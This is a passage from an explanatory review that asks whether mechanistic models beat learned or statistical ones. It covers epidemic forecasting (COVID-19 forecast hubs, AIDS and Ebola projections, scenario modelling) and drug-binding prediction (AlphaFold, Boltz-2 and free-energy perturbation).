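The two best individual models were mechanistic, which is the strongest result for transmission models in this section. But scores varied more within each type of model than between types. UCLA-SuEIR is a compartment model like UMass-MechBayes, yet it had more than twice the error. Much of the difference came from prediction intervals that were too narrow, as fewer than a third of outcomes fell inside UCLA-SuEIR's 95% intervals.

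Of the 26 models other than the hub's own ensemble and baseline, 17 beat the baseline, eight did worse, and one, itself a simple random walk, tied with it. Fewer models beat the baseline at short range: 11 had a lower average WIS one week ahead, compared with 19 four weeks ahead. Repeating the last figure forecasts the next week well because deaths change little from one week to the next, but it does poorly further ahead.

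Mechanistic models are also better suited to forecasting deaths than cases. Most people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected, and many are already in the case reports. A model with a realistic delay between infection and death can use those reports to predict deaths. Cases have no such early signal. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, in September 2021 the hub removed case forecasts beyond one week from its main ensemble because they were unreliable, but it kept death forecasts up to four weeks.

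Raw comparisons between model types can mislead because teams forecast different weeks and places, some of which are harder to predict. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* adjusted for this, using 181,851 forecasts of cases and deaths from 47 models in the European COVID-19 hub. Model types seemed to differ in accuracy before the adjustment, but there was little systematic difference after it. Models built for a single country did slightly better than those that covered several. Only a few of the 47 models were truly independent of one another, so the study could have missed a modest effect of model type.

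Results are similar in the current US hub. According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, its top individual models include an autoregression, a machine-learning model built from decision trees and a model based on the renewal equation.

### Simulated outbreaks

Real epidemics give few independent tests, because neighbouring states often have the same wave at the same time. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, the 14-model comparison described earlier, avoids this problem by using 324 simulated outbreaks. The researchers created them by halving or doubling four properties of the disease and combining these changes with four patterns of movement, such as lockdowns or a seasonal cycle. They then repeated the test with data on COVID-19 patients in Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the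 US.

The table gives average errors in the number of hospital patients, as a percentage of the true number, after the researchers dropped each model's worst 5% of forecasts.

| Model | Simulated, 7 days | Simulated, 14 days | COVID-19, 7 days | COVID-19, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past week's average (baseline) | 55 | 100 | 26 | 38 |
| Exponential curve | 17 | 39 | 22 | 49 |
| Vector autoregression | 31 | 110 | 22 | 44 |
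| SEIR with movement data | 21 | 41 | 21 | 44 |
| SIR with hospital stage, version 2 | 37 | 57 | 18 | 31 |

In the simulations, an exponential curve beat all seven transmission models on this measure, even though a transmission process had generated the data. But its uncertainty ranges were often far too wide, so it ranked poorly on WIS. The vector autoregression, which predicts patients, infections and movement together from their recent values, had the best average WIS rank. It used perfect, up-to-date infection counts, which no real forecaster has. When the researchers delayed its inputs, it lost more accuracy than the SEIR model did.

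A transmission model given the true average recovery times ranked about the same as one that had to estimate them, so knowing the disease better hardly helped. The identifiability problem does little harm over two weeks, because different combinations of rates give almost the same forecast.

In the simulations, every transmission model had a better average rank at 14 days ahead than at 7, while every autoregressive model except the baseline had a worse one. This fits the idea that modelling the mechanism helps more at longer lead times. On the real COVID-19 data, though, only three of the seven transmission models had a better WIS rank at 14 days than at 7. At 14 days, 12 of the 13 models had a larger percentage error than the baseline. The exception, in the last row of the table, was a transmission model, but with 13 models tested on five countries, that could be luck.

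### Why the mechanism adds so little over a few weeks

An SIR model, unlike an exponential curve, accounts for the shrinking number of susceptible people, but over a few weeks this seldom matters. If 2% of the susceptible population catches the disease in the next four weeks, R falls from 1.20 to about 1.18, a change much smaller than the usual uncertainty in R.

Behaviour can change R far more. If people in the renewal example above became cautious just after the forecast and R dropped to 0.9, infections two weeks later would be 939 instead of 1,531. The exponential forecast would be wrong for the same reason. Neither method includes any information about next week's behaviour, and only seven of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues scored explicitly assumed that behaviour would change. The next section covers what a transmission model can do when a disease is new or a government changes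 policy.

Reporting delays reduce the advantage further. If the latest reliable data describe infections from ten days ago, a two-week forecast has to project more than three weeks ahead. Bosse and colleagues ran into this problem with their renewal model. It at first held R constant from two weeks before each forecast, but a month into the contest they began holding it constant only from the forecast date.

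Data from past winters contain information that transmission equations for seasonal influenza lack, such as when the peak usually comes and how high it tends to be. In *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting*, Andronico, Paireau and Cauchemez (2024) point out that modellers usually start a mechanistic model afresh each season, so it can produce epidemics unlike any on record. Their own transmission model also uses data from earlier seasons.

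*Data Assimilation Substitutes for Biological Complexity in Hybrid Influenza Forecasting Models* tested a hybrid model that forecast hospital admissions in North Carolina four weeks ahead, over eight past seasons. Training on earlier seasons improved accuracy by 22.4%, and adding data on emergency department visits improved it by another 5.3%. Adding biological detail, such as several influenza subtypes and immunity carried over from earlier seasons, improved accuracy little or not at all. The study covered only one state and one family of models, but it compared the effects of these additions within the same model, which contests between teams can't do. A simplified version of the model also ranked among the top ensemble performers in the 2025–26 FluSight contest.

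### Why ensembles usually win

The hub ensemble beat every individual model at forecasting US deaths. CDC's influenza ensemble was among the top forecasts in every season that Hines and colleagues reviewed, and in 2023–24 it beat 27 of 28 models. In Europe, an ensemble did better than the baseline and individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds over two winters (*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators*, 2026).

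Part of this is arithmetic. For the average of several forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts around their average

Suppose three models forecast 80, 120 and 130 admissions, and 100 people are admitted. The average forecast is 110, with a squared error of 100. The models' own squared errors average 567. The difference, 467, always equals the variance among the forecasts, so the average forecast's squared error can never exceed the models' average squared error, and averaging helps most when the forecasts differ most. The average forecast can still be less accurate than the best model, although in this example it is more accurate than all three.

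Most hubs now combine forecasts by taking the median, which also limits the effect of a single extreme forecast. On the real COVID-19 data in the 14-model test, the median had an error of 27% at 14 days, against 38% for the baseline, even though nearly all the individual models did worse than the baseline. On US deaths, the ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. Combining models does not guarantee a good forecast. One team's own ensemble had a relative WIS of 3.17, the worst of all 28.

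If one type of model were reliably better, hubs could improve their combined forecasts by giving it more weight. The FluSight Network weighted 21 mechanistic and statistical systems by past accuracy, and *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S* reports that CDC adopted its method for 2018–19. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* reports that during the pandemic, weighting worked well for deaths, where good models tended to stay good, but less well for cases, where the ranking changed from week to week.

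The ranking changes partly because models do badly at different stages of an epidemic. Around the peak of England's 2024–25 influenza season, a cubic regression was the least helpful ensemble member because it tended to extend the earlier growth, while models that predicted a flat line did well (*Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*). In the simulated outbreaks, the vector autoregression did best during fast growth and the SEIR model did best when transmission had almost stopped. This is a reason to keep transmission models in an ensemble even when they aren't the most accurate on their own.

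Averaging forecasts can't remove an error they all share. The US ensemble tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In 2023–24, the middle 50% range of CDC's national influenza forecast missed both the rise in November and the decline in January.

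## Do transmission models do better when an outbreak is new or policy changes?

Unlike seasonal influenza, a new disease has no data from past seasons, so a statistical model has only a few weeks of counts to fit. Lauer and colleagues argue that mechanistic models may have an advantage early on, because assumptions about transmission can stand in for some of the missing data. They also warn that the forecasts depend heavily on those assumptions.

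### A bell curve for AIDS

In 1840 the British statistician William Farr proposed that epidemics rise and fall in a roughly symmetrical, bell-shaped pattern. In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied Farr's law to the number of AIDS cases diagnosed in the United States each year from 1982 to 1987. On a bell-shaped (normal) curve, the yearly growth factor shrinks by a constant proportion:

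next year's growth factor = this year's growth factor × k

*Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) describes a forecast that multiplied the yearly growth factor in cases by a constant, k = 0.8647, to get the next year's growth factor. The forecast started from 19,333 cases counted in 1987 and 21,978 projected for 1988, a growth factor of 1.137. Multiplying that by k gives 0.983, so cases would fall slightly in 1989, to 21,604. Repeating the step gives about 8,600 cases in 1992 and 920 in 1995, with a total of around 200,000 for the whole epidemic.

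The curve fitted the six years of data closely, but the projection was far too low. CDC's *Epidemiology of HIV/AIDS* puts the peak at 77,916 cases in 1992, nine times the projected number. A broader definition of AIDS, introduced in 1993, accounts for part of that peak. But CDC's *HIV and AIDS* shows that about a third of the 774,467 cases reported by the end of 2000, or roughly 258,000, had been reported by the end of 1992. The count had therefore passed the projected total before the definition changed.

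Accounting for the delay between HIV infection and AIDS would have exposed the error. Japanese modellers assumed that this delay averaged about nine years, so most AIDS cases in the early 1990s would come from people who already had the virus. The CDC later estimated that about 150,000 Americans a year were becoming infected in the mid-1980s. Nishiura reports that critics pointed out the problem soon after publication, because a survey from the late 1980s implied that five times as many people had HIV as the curve predicted would develop AIDS.

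The usual mechanistic method, back-calculation, uses this delay:

AIDS cases in year t = sum over x of (people infected in year t − x) × (share who develop AIDS x years after infection)

Epidemiologists estimate past infections from reported AIDS cases, then project the cases those infections will cause. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* reports that the CDC's projections from this method were too high at first and fell over four successive versions as estimates of infections and incubation times improved.

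### A bell curve for COVID-19 deaths

Thirty years later the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, used a similar curve for COVID-19. Its first model, released in March 2020, fitted total deaths so far, D, with:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve. Total deaths level off at p, α sets how steeply they rise, and daily deaths peak on day β and then fall as fast as they rose. Most American states had too few deaths to determine these three numbers, so IHME also used data from places where the outbreak was further along, at first mainly Wuhan in China, and adjusted for when each state had introduced social distancing. It also assumed that distancing would continue.

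In early April the model projected about 60,000 US deaths by early August, but the country passed that number around the end of April. The formula had no term for transmission, so it could not represent a long plateau or a second wave.

The model's uncertainty intervals were too narrow for the day-to-day variation in reported deaths, even one day ahead. *Learning as We Go* (2020), by Marchant, Samia and colleagues, compared the model's forecasts for each state with the next day's deaths. As many as 70% of outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals, when only 5% should have. Unforeseeable policy changes explain little of this error, because the forecasts were only a day ahead.

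In May 2020 IHME added an SEIR transmission model. The redesigned version, listed as IHME-SEIR in the previous section's table of death forecasts, beat the baseline, but its prediction intervals were still much too narrow.

### The Ebola projections of 2014

By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 Ebola cases, and the total was doubling about every 20 days. In September CDC published projections from a spreadsheet transmission model, described in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues). If nothing changed, the two countries would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The whole epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017).

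CDC's defence is that the 550,000 figure was not a forecast. It assumed no further interventions and no change in behaviour, and CDC wrote in the same report that the higher projections would become very unlikely as countries carried out their plans. In another of the report's scenarios, by late December about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings with less risk of transmission, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January.

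A simple average shows the effect of isolation. Suppose a patient who is not isolated infects 1.8 others and an isolated patient infects 0.2. With 18% of patients isolated, roughly the starting level in CDC's Liberia scenario, each patient infects 1.5 others on average. At 50%, the average is 1.0 and the epidemic stops growing. At 70%, it is 0.68, and the epidemic shrinks about as fast as it had been growing.

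In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues at the CDC later called the first estimates a worst-case scenario and said these estimates had helped persuade governments to send aid quickly. They also cite a model-based estimate that treatment units, community care centres and safe burials prevented about 9,100 cases between 23 September and 31 October 2014.

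The defence is partly fair, because the projection's conditions did not hold. But there is also evidence that the model exaggerated how fast cases would grow without outside intervention. Chowell and colleagues report that cases in individual districts grew more slowly than exponentially after the first few rounds of transmission. This happened even in Guéckédou, Guinea, where the epidemic probably began and where there had not yet been a large-scale response.

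A common formula for slower growth is:

dC/dt = r × Cᵖ

With p = 1, total cases C grow exponentially. With p between 0 and 1, they grow more slowly. Suppose two outbreaks both have 100 cases and are adding 20 a week, but one has p = 1 and the other has p = 0.5. After two weeks they have 149 and 144 cases, too close to tell apart in real reports. After 20 weeks they have about 5,460 and 900.

CDC checked its model's accuracy over about two weeks, too short a period to reveal this problem. The model gave 2,618 cases for Liberia on 9 September, against 2,407 reported, and 1,505 for Sierra Leone on 13 September, against 1,620 reported. These were also running totals, and about 2,900 of the 4,000 reported cases were already in the count by the end of August, so the check barely tested how well the model predicted new cases.

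Other teams made similar errors. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 studies. Of 22 models that assumed no new measures, 18 predicted too many cases. The percentage error grew by 29% with each extra week of lead time, or nearly eightfold over eight weeks. Models that limited growth, for example with a decay term or uneven contact between places, had 90% lower errors.

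A decay term can be pure curve fitting, so a formula with no mechanism sometimes forecast better than a transmission model. But this was mostly because the transmission models used the wrong mechanism. The simplest ones assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, whereas more than 70% of Ebola transmission could occur within families, where the virus soon runs out of new people to infect. Chowell and colleagues describe a simulation of individual Liberians in their households that did reproduce the slower growth, but it needed detailed data on households, travel and clinics.

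Overconfidence was also a problem. Many modellers fitted running totals, in which each week's number includes all the earlier ones and their reporting errors. Methods that treat these totals as independent overstate how much information the data contain. Chretien and colleagues found that confidence intervals for R₀ were typically about 85% narrower when modellers used totals instead of weekly counts. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) warn that such practices can produce large errors and hide them.

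### A contest on simulated Ebola outbreaks

The real Ebola epidemic happened once and was nearly over before anyone could organise a forecasting contest, so in 2015 researchers ran one on outbreaks simulated with a detailed model of individual people in Liberia. *The RAPIDD Ebola Forecasting Challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2017) compared eight modelling approaches on 140 targets, with forecasts made at five points in the outbreaks. Interventions brought three of the four outbreaks under control. The fourth stayed out of control, despite a temporary dip in cases (*Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations*).

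More complex models were no more accurate. The best forecasts of weekly cases came from models with few parameters, fitted to a short, recent part of the outbreak, and an average of all eight approaches did better still. Every team forecast the uncontrolled outbreak poorly. Lauer and colleagues describe the mechanistic and statistical entries as fairly comparable, although the contest did not explicitly compare the two types. As with the simulated outbreaks in the previous section, mechanistic models had no clear advantage even though a transmission process generated the data.

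A simple model also won a contest to forecast a real emerging disease, chikungunya in the Americas. It assumed that the rate of new cases rises and falls as a parabola, much like the logistic equation. Lauer and colleagues call it quasi-mechanistic because its parameters approximate those of an SIR model.

### How often did the scenarios come true?

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub tried to separate errors caused by wrong assumptions from errors caused by wrong models. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it published 14 rounds of projections, each combining four to nine teams' models and covering the next 12 to 52 weeks. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which paired two values of one uncertain quantity with two values of another. For example, a round might pair high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant.

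In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first checked the scenarios' assumptions. They could evaluate 19 of the 28 assumed quantities, and for 14 of those 19 the true value mostly lay between the two assumed values. They lacked the data to evaluate assumptions about restrictions such as distancing. In half the rounds, a variant that no scenario had included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

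They then scored the projections only for weeks before such a variant took over, and only for the scenarios closest to what happened. These made up 31% of the total. The comparison forecasts in the table's second row come from the US Forecast Hub and were made four weeks before each outcome.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill against "no change" | 46% | 39% | 58% |
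| WIS relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Same, for the median individual model | 40% | 42% | 42% |

The skill is substantial for projections months ahead, but a "no change" baseline is easy to beat over that period. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best scenarios afterwards also favours the Hub. But the four-week forecasts usually had newer data, so it is unsurprising that the Hub scored worse than they did.

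The projections were weakest when cases, admissions or deaths were increasing, which is when they matter most. The ensemble's median correctly identified only 24% of these periods. If the models respond correctly to their assumptions, the scenarios closest to reality should also score best. They did so in 24 of 42 comparisons.

The Hub's projections were worse for the Delta variant than for Omicron. Before Delta spread, the Hub's assumed range for its transmissibility was about right, yet the projections missed the timing and size of the wave and scored worse than in any other period. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection waned faster than expected, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people changed their behaviour during a lull in early summer. For Omicron, modellers had early data from South Africa, and behaviour stayed fairly stable. The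 Hub's projections of cases and admissions beat even the four-week forecasts.

The Hub's evaluation included no statistical competitor at long lead times, but a French study did. *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France* (Massey, Boennec and colleagues, 2024) compared a transmission model's 2021 forecasts of intensive-care occupancy with three statistical baselines, for France and its regions. Vaccination, new variants and changing restrictions all affected transmission that year. Two weeks ahead, the model beat the "no change" baseline in only 4 of 14 areas and lost in 5 to the baseline that combined two time-series methods. Four weeks ahead, it never lost by a statistically significant margin and won 10 of 42 comparisons. This is modest evidence, from one model in one country, that the mechanism helps more at longer lead times.

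### When people react to the epidemic

Real epidemics often slow long before susceptible people run out, because people become frightened and stay away from each other. A simple way to represent this is to let the reproduction number fall as daily deaths, D, rise:

R = R₀ / (1 + D/h)

Here h is the number of daily deaths at which people halve their risky contacts. Growth stops when R reaches 1, which happens at D = h(R₀ − 1). If R₀ is 2.5, deaths stop growing at 30 a day in a city where h is 20 and at 150 a day in a city where h is 100. While deaths are near zero, the two epidemics grow almost identically, so we can't tell them apart from early data.

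The feedback also changes the shape of the epidemic. When deaths fall, people start meeting again and R rises, so deaths tend to hover near the stopping level until immunity builds up. Because deaths come weeks after infection, people react late, which can turn the plateau into a series of waves. Neither a symmetrical bell curve nor an SIR model with a fixed β produces such plateaus or waves.

It is easy to add the feedback term to a transmission model but hard to estimate h, which depends on news coverage, trust in government and whether people can afford to stay at home, and may drift as they tire of precautions. *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* describes weekly Ebola forecasts, made in London, that kept the known stages of the disease but let transmission vary at random instead of specifying why it changed. This allows for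 changes in behaviour without predicting them, so the uncertainty has to widen with lead time.

Forecasts can change behaviour. Chowell and colleagues think the dire Ebola estimates probably helped bring about the strong international response. Lauer and colleagues therefore recommend separate forecasts for different interventions.

### Comparing policies

Officials often need to know which of two policies is better more than they need exact case counts for either. A transmission model can run both from the same starting state, so some errors affect both runs equally. In CDC's Ebola model, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day if treatment units began expanding on 23 September and at 4,178, or 3.1 times as many, if expansion began a month later. An uncertain correction for unreported cases raised the peaks to 3,408 and 10,646 but left the ratio the same.

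The ratio is stable because it depends mainly on how fast cases were growing. Cases that double every 20 days increase 2.8-fold in 30 days. The advice not to wait was therefore better supported than the 550,000 figure, although slower-than-exponential growth would have reduced the effect of delay too.

Errors do not always cancel. In the earlier SIR example, the effect of halving contacts depended on rates that early data could not determine. Running several models helps show whether a policy's advantage depends on such assumptions. The Scenario Modeling Hub did this for childhood vaccination and updated boosters. Its projections informed the decision to recommend those boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022.

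Nobody can score that comparison directly, because the United States did not also go through the same winter without the recommendation, and Howerton and colleagues did not try to. A fitted curve can make such a comparison only if an earlier epidemic happened under the policy in question, which is why IHME's first model depended on data from Wuhan.

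## Does physics predict how drug molecules bind better than learned models do?

Most medicines are small molecules that attach to a protein and change how it works. To judge a new molecule, chemists need to know the protein's shape, the molecule's position in it (its pose) and how tightly the two bind (the affinity). Laboratories can measure all three, but chemists could make far more molecules than anyone could test, so they try to predict the results first.

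Affinity matters because it affects the dose. Chemists express it as the dissociation constant, Kd, the drug concentration at which half the copies of the protein have a drug molecule attached:

share of protein occupied = concentration / (concentration + Kd)

At a concentration of 50 nanomolar, a drug with a Kd of 10 nanomolar occupies 83% of its target, and one with a Kd of 100 nanomolar occupies 33%. A drug that needs a high concentration is more likely to bind other proteins too and cause side effects. Binding strength doesn't determine whether acting on the protein helps the patient.

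### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In principle, a computer can simulate the folding by calculating the forces between atoms and moving the atoms step by step. But each step covers only a few millionths of a billionth of a second, so a protein that takes a millisecond to fold needs hundreds of billions of steps. Small errors in the calculated forces can also make a wrong shape look stable.

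Learned models predict protein structures much better than physics-based models do. Every two years since 1994, teams in a blind contest called CASP have predicted structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020, the median error of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The leading rivals also used neural networks, so the gap mainly reflects AlphaFold's lead over other learned methods.

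AlphaFold learned from known structures and also used evolutionary data that a simulation lacks. Related proteins in different species usually have the same shape but slightly different sequences. If position 75 in the chain changes to a smaller amino acid whenever position 20 changes to a larger one, the two positions are probably touching, even though they are far apart along the chain. A table of related sequences, called an alignment, can reveal many such contacts, which a simulation would have to find by trial and error.

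*MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) measured how much alignments help Boltz-2, a network that predicts the structure of a protein and a drug molecule together. For 50 proteins with no close relatives in a standard collection of structures, adding an alignment raised the share of correct poses from 2% to 46%. For 50 proteins from well-studied families, the share was 66% with or without one. Because nothing else in the model changed, this is good evidence that evolutionary data make up for a lack of familiar examples.

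Current methods still depend on such data. A Chinese team that won several categories of the latest CASP used expanded evolutionary information and combined several prediction programs, according to the Xinhua report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026). General-purpose coding agents can predict structures reasonably well, but *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that their accuracy drops sharply without access to sequence and structure databases.

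### Where the molecule sits

The older way to predict a pose is docking. A docking program tries many positions for the molecule and scores each one with a quick formula for effects such as hydrogen bonds and overlapping atoms. The formula's terms have a physical meaning, but developers usually fit the weights of those terms to data.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structures of the protein and the bound molecule together, an approach known as co-folding. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, summarise its results on the PoseBusters benchmark, which counts a pose as correct if it is within 2 ångströms of the true one. Without being told where the molecule binds, AlphaFold 3 got about 81% right, compared with 38% for the best earlier method, a neural network. Given the binding site, it got over 93% right,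 compared with about 60% for the docking program AutoDock Vina. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* cautions that overlap with the training data may have raised such scores.

Co-folding models also did best in a contest on proteins from the viruses that cause COVID-19 and MERS. Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) report in *Boltz-2* that all six top entries were adapted versions of AlphaFold 3 or Boltz-1, the predecessor of Boltz-2. Some also used physics to refine the structures. Contestants could train on 770 structures of similar molecules bound to the same two proteins, which favours learned models.

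### A free-energy calculation, step by step

Physics has done better at predicting affinity. The quantity to calculate is the binding free energy:

ΔG = RT ln(Kd)

Here RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) at room temperature, and Kd is in moles per litre. A Kd of 100 nanomolar gives −9.5 kcal/mol and one of 10 nanomolar gives −10.9, so a tenfold change in Kd corresponds to 1.36 kcal/mol. A difference of 1 kcal/mol corresponds to a 5.4-fold change in Kd.

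Simulating a drug as it drifts into a protein and out again would usually take too long. Free-energy perturbation (FEP) instead compares two similar molecules, A and B, by gradually turning one into the other inside the computer. No such change happens in nature, but a free-energy difference depends only on the start and end states, so the route doesn't matter. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with a structure of the protein with molecule A in place, add water, and assign charges and forces to all the atoms.
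2. Divide the change from A to B into perhaps a dozen stages, in which the molecule is partly A and partly B.
3. Simulate the moving atoms at each stage. *Evaluating Electrostatic Embedding MLIP/MM for Relative Binding Free Energy Calculations* (2026) used 3 nanoseconds per stage, or roughly a million time steps, and ran each calculation three times.
4. Estimate the free-energy cost of moving from each stage to the next, and add up the costs.
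5. Repeat the change from A to B in water without the protein, and subtract that total.

If the change requires 10.6 kcal/mol in the protein and 12.0 in water, the difference is −1.4, so B binds about ten times more tightly than A. After comparing many pairs, chemists can combine the differences into one estimate per molecule.

The simplest formula for step 4 is:

cost = −RT ln(average of e^(−ΔU/RT))

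ΔU is how much the energy of a snapshot from the simulation would change under the next stage's settings. If two snapshots have ΔU values of 0.2 and 1.0, the calculated free energy change is 0.47, below their average of 0.6, because the formula gives extra weight to low values. A few rare arrangements of the atoms with low ΔU can therefore strongly affect the result, and a simulation that never reaches them will give the wrong answer.

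The error is typically around 1 kcal/mol when the protein suits the method and experts have prepared it carefully. If B binds five times more tightly than A, an error of that size could make the two look about equal, or make B seem to bind nearly 30 times more tightly.

The forces in step 1 come from a force field, a set of formulas whose parameters developers fit to experiments and quantum calculations, so some curve fitting remains, as it does in a weather model's parameterisations. Researchers are also starting to derive more of the force field from data. *Training a force field for proteins and small molecules from scratch* (2026) tested a learned force field in free-energy calculations on 8 protein–drug systems.

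### Learning affinity from past measurements

The curve-fitting alternative is regression on molecules whose binding affinity has already been measured. A program counts the chemical fragments in each molecule, and a model learns to predict affinity from those counts. This works because similar molecules tend to bind similarly, though adding a single atom sometimes changes the affinity greatly.

*STORM* (Pandit, Koodli and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to many proteins at once. It averages the predictions of 15 small neural networks trained on 1.7 million measurements. The networks receive fragment counts and other simple descriptions of the molecule, and most also receive database labels for the protein, such as its family, but none receives any three-dimensional structure.

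Boltz-2 takes a protein's amino-acid sequence, an alignment, and the molecule's atoms and bonds, and predicts the structure of the protein and molecule together. A second network then estimates affinity from that structure and from the first network's internal values. The developers trained it on about 1.2 million affinity values and on millions of labels that record only whether a molecule binds. Like STORM, it learned mainly from differences between molecules in the same assay (one laboratory's series of tests), because results from different laboratories are hard to compare.

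### Scores on the same molecules

The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured affinity within each assay, averaged over assays. FEP+ is a commercial free-energy program. IsoDDE is a private system from Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun out of Google DeepMind. The scores for both come from a trade-press article, *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

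| Method | Four kinases | OpenFE set (39 proteins) | CASP16 (2 proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEP+ (physics) | 0.78 | 0.72 | none |
| IsoDDE (learned) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Boltz-2, developers' figures | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Boltz-2, rerun by Pandit and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| STORM (no structure) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

FEP+ was clearly more accurate than Boltz-2, by about 0.1 on both sets where the two can be compared. Isomorphic Labs (2026) says that IsoDDE can surpass physics-based methods without an experimental structure, but its lead on the OpenFE set is only 0.01, and its larger lead on the kinases is based on 87 measurements. STORM's standard errors on the two sets were 0.02 and 0.05, which suggests roughly how much such scores vary by chance.

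Nobody outside the company can check whether IsoDDE was trained on similar molecules. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* quotes the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who called IsoDDE a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details". Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data were essential to IsoDDE's results.

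The CASP16 column contains hindcasts. The contest's original entrants made their predictions blind, with weeks to prepare, using a mixture of learning and physics. Boltz-2's developers ran their model on the same 140 molecules afterwards, and it beat every entry. *Ruby* (2026), a paper on a newer affinity model, notes that IsoDDE's published report doesn't establish that IsoDDE was tested on exactly the same molecules. STORM's training data included other measurements on both proteins.

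STORM did about as well as Boltz-2 on these three sets without any information about the protein's shape. A model can therefore reach such a score from past measurements alone, so the score isn't evidence that a network has learned the physics of binding. Boltz-2 may still use shape, because two models can reach the same score in different ways.

Learned models run much faster than FEP. A Boltz-2 developer quoted in the trade magazine Drug Discovery and Development said the model takes 20 seconds per molecule, while FEP takes 6 to 12 hours. On a slower chip, Pandit and colleagues timed Boltz-2 at about 45 seconds and STORM at 18 millionths of a second. A chemist with a million candidates can't run FEP on all of them, so FEP's better accuracy is of little use at that stage.

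The learned models did worse on assays from routine drug research than on the benchmarks. Pandit and colleagues also tested them on 449 newly published assays covering 278 proteins. STORM's correlation was 0.35 and Boltz-2's was 0.30. In eight internal assays at the drug company Recursion, Boltz-2's correlation exceeded 0.55 in three, and its accuracy was limited in the other five. Passaro and colleagues say that FEP results vary similarly, but neither test included FEP on the same molecules.

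The largest independent test is hard to interpret. In *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Boltz-2 on 38,482 compounds for two proteins, one from the COVID-19 virus and one involved in cancer. They compared its predicted affinities with those from ESMACS, their own physics-based method, and found weak to moderate correlations. Among the 100 compounds that Boltz-2 ranked highest for each protein, they found no significant correlation.

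The main comparison was therefore between two predictions, so a disagreement doesn't show which was wrong. ESMACS is also simpler than FEP, since it treats water as a continuous medium and leaves out part of the entropy. An earlier project had used ESMACS scores to steer a program that designed many of these compounds, so some may score well because of errors in ESMACS. The top 100 also have similar Boltz-2 scores because of how they were chosen, which would lower the correlation even if both methods were good. The study found a more definite fault in Boltz-2, whose structures often implied the wrong number of hydrogen atoms in the drug.

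Boltz-2's advantage over docking varies between tests against laboratory data. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reviews a test in which Boltz-2 barely beat commercial docking programs at predicting how tightly molecules bind to ten varied proteins. In another, it was better at telling molecules that bind from those that don't. Given one of each, it would rank the binder higher about 75% of the time, compared with 58–65% for docking.

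### Proteins unlike those in the training data

Boltz-2's developers removed proteins from its affinity training data if they were at least 90% identical to a protein in the FEP benchmarks. This filter still leaves in close relatives, such as a protein that is 80% identical. All the proteins in the four-protein set are kinases, which are among the most studied families in drug research.

To measure how much this familiarity matters, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues grouped proteins into families with at least roughly 30% sequence identity and counted the published structures in each. For Nesso-1, a newer open model similar to Boltz-2, the correlation between predicted and measured affinity was about 0.1 in the families with the fewest published structures and 0.5 in those with the most.

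They compared this with a random forest that used only the molecule's fragments and the protein's overall mix of amino acids. They trained the random forest without any protein from the family it was tested on, and its accuracy hardly depended on how well studied the family was. On families with five or fewer structures, the random forest scored 0.41 and Nesso-1 scored 0.32. The random forest scored higher than Boltz-2, 0.51 against 0.31, but on only 189 complexes, so that difference could be chance.

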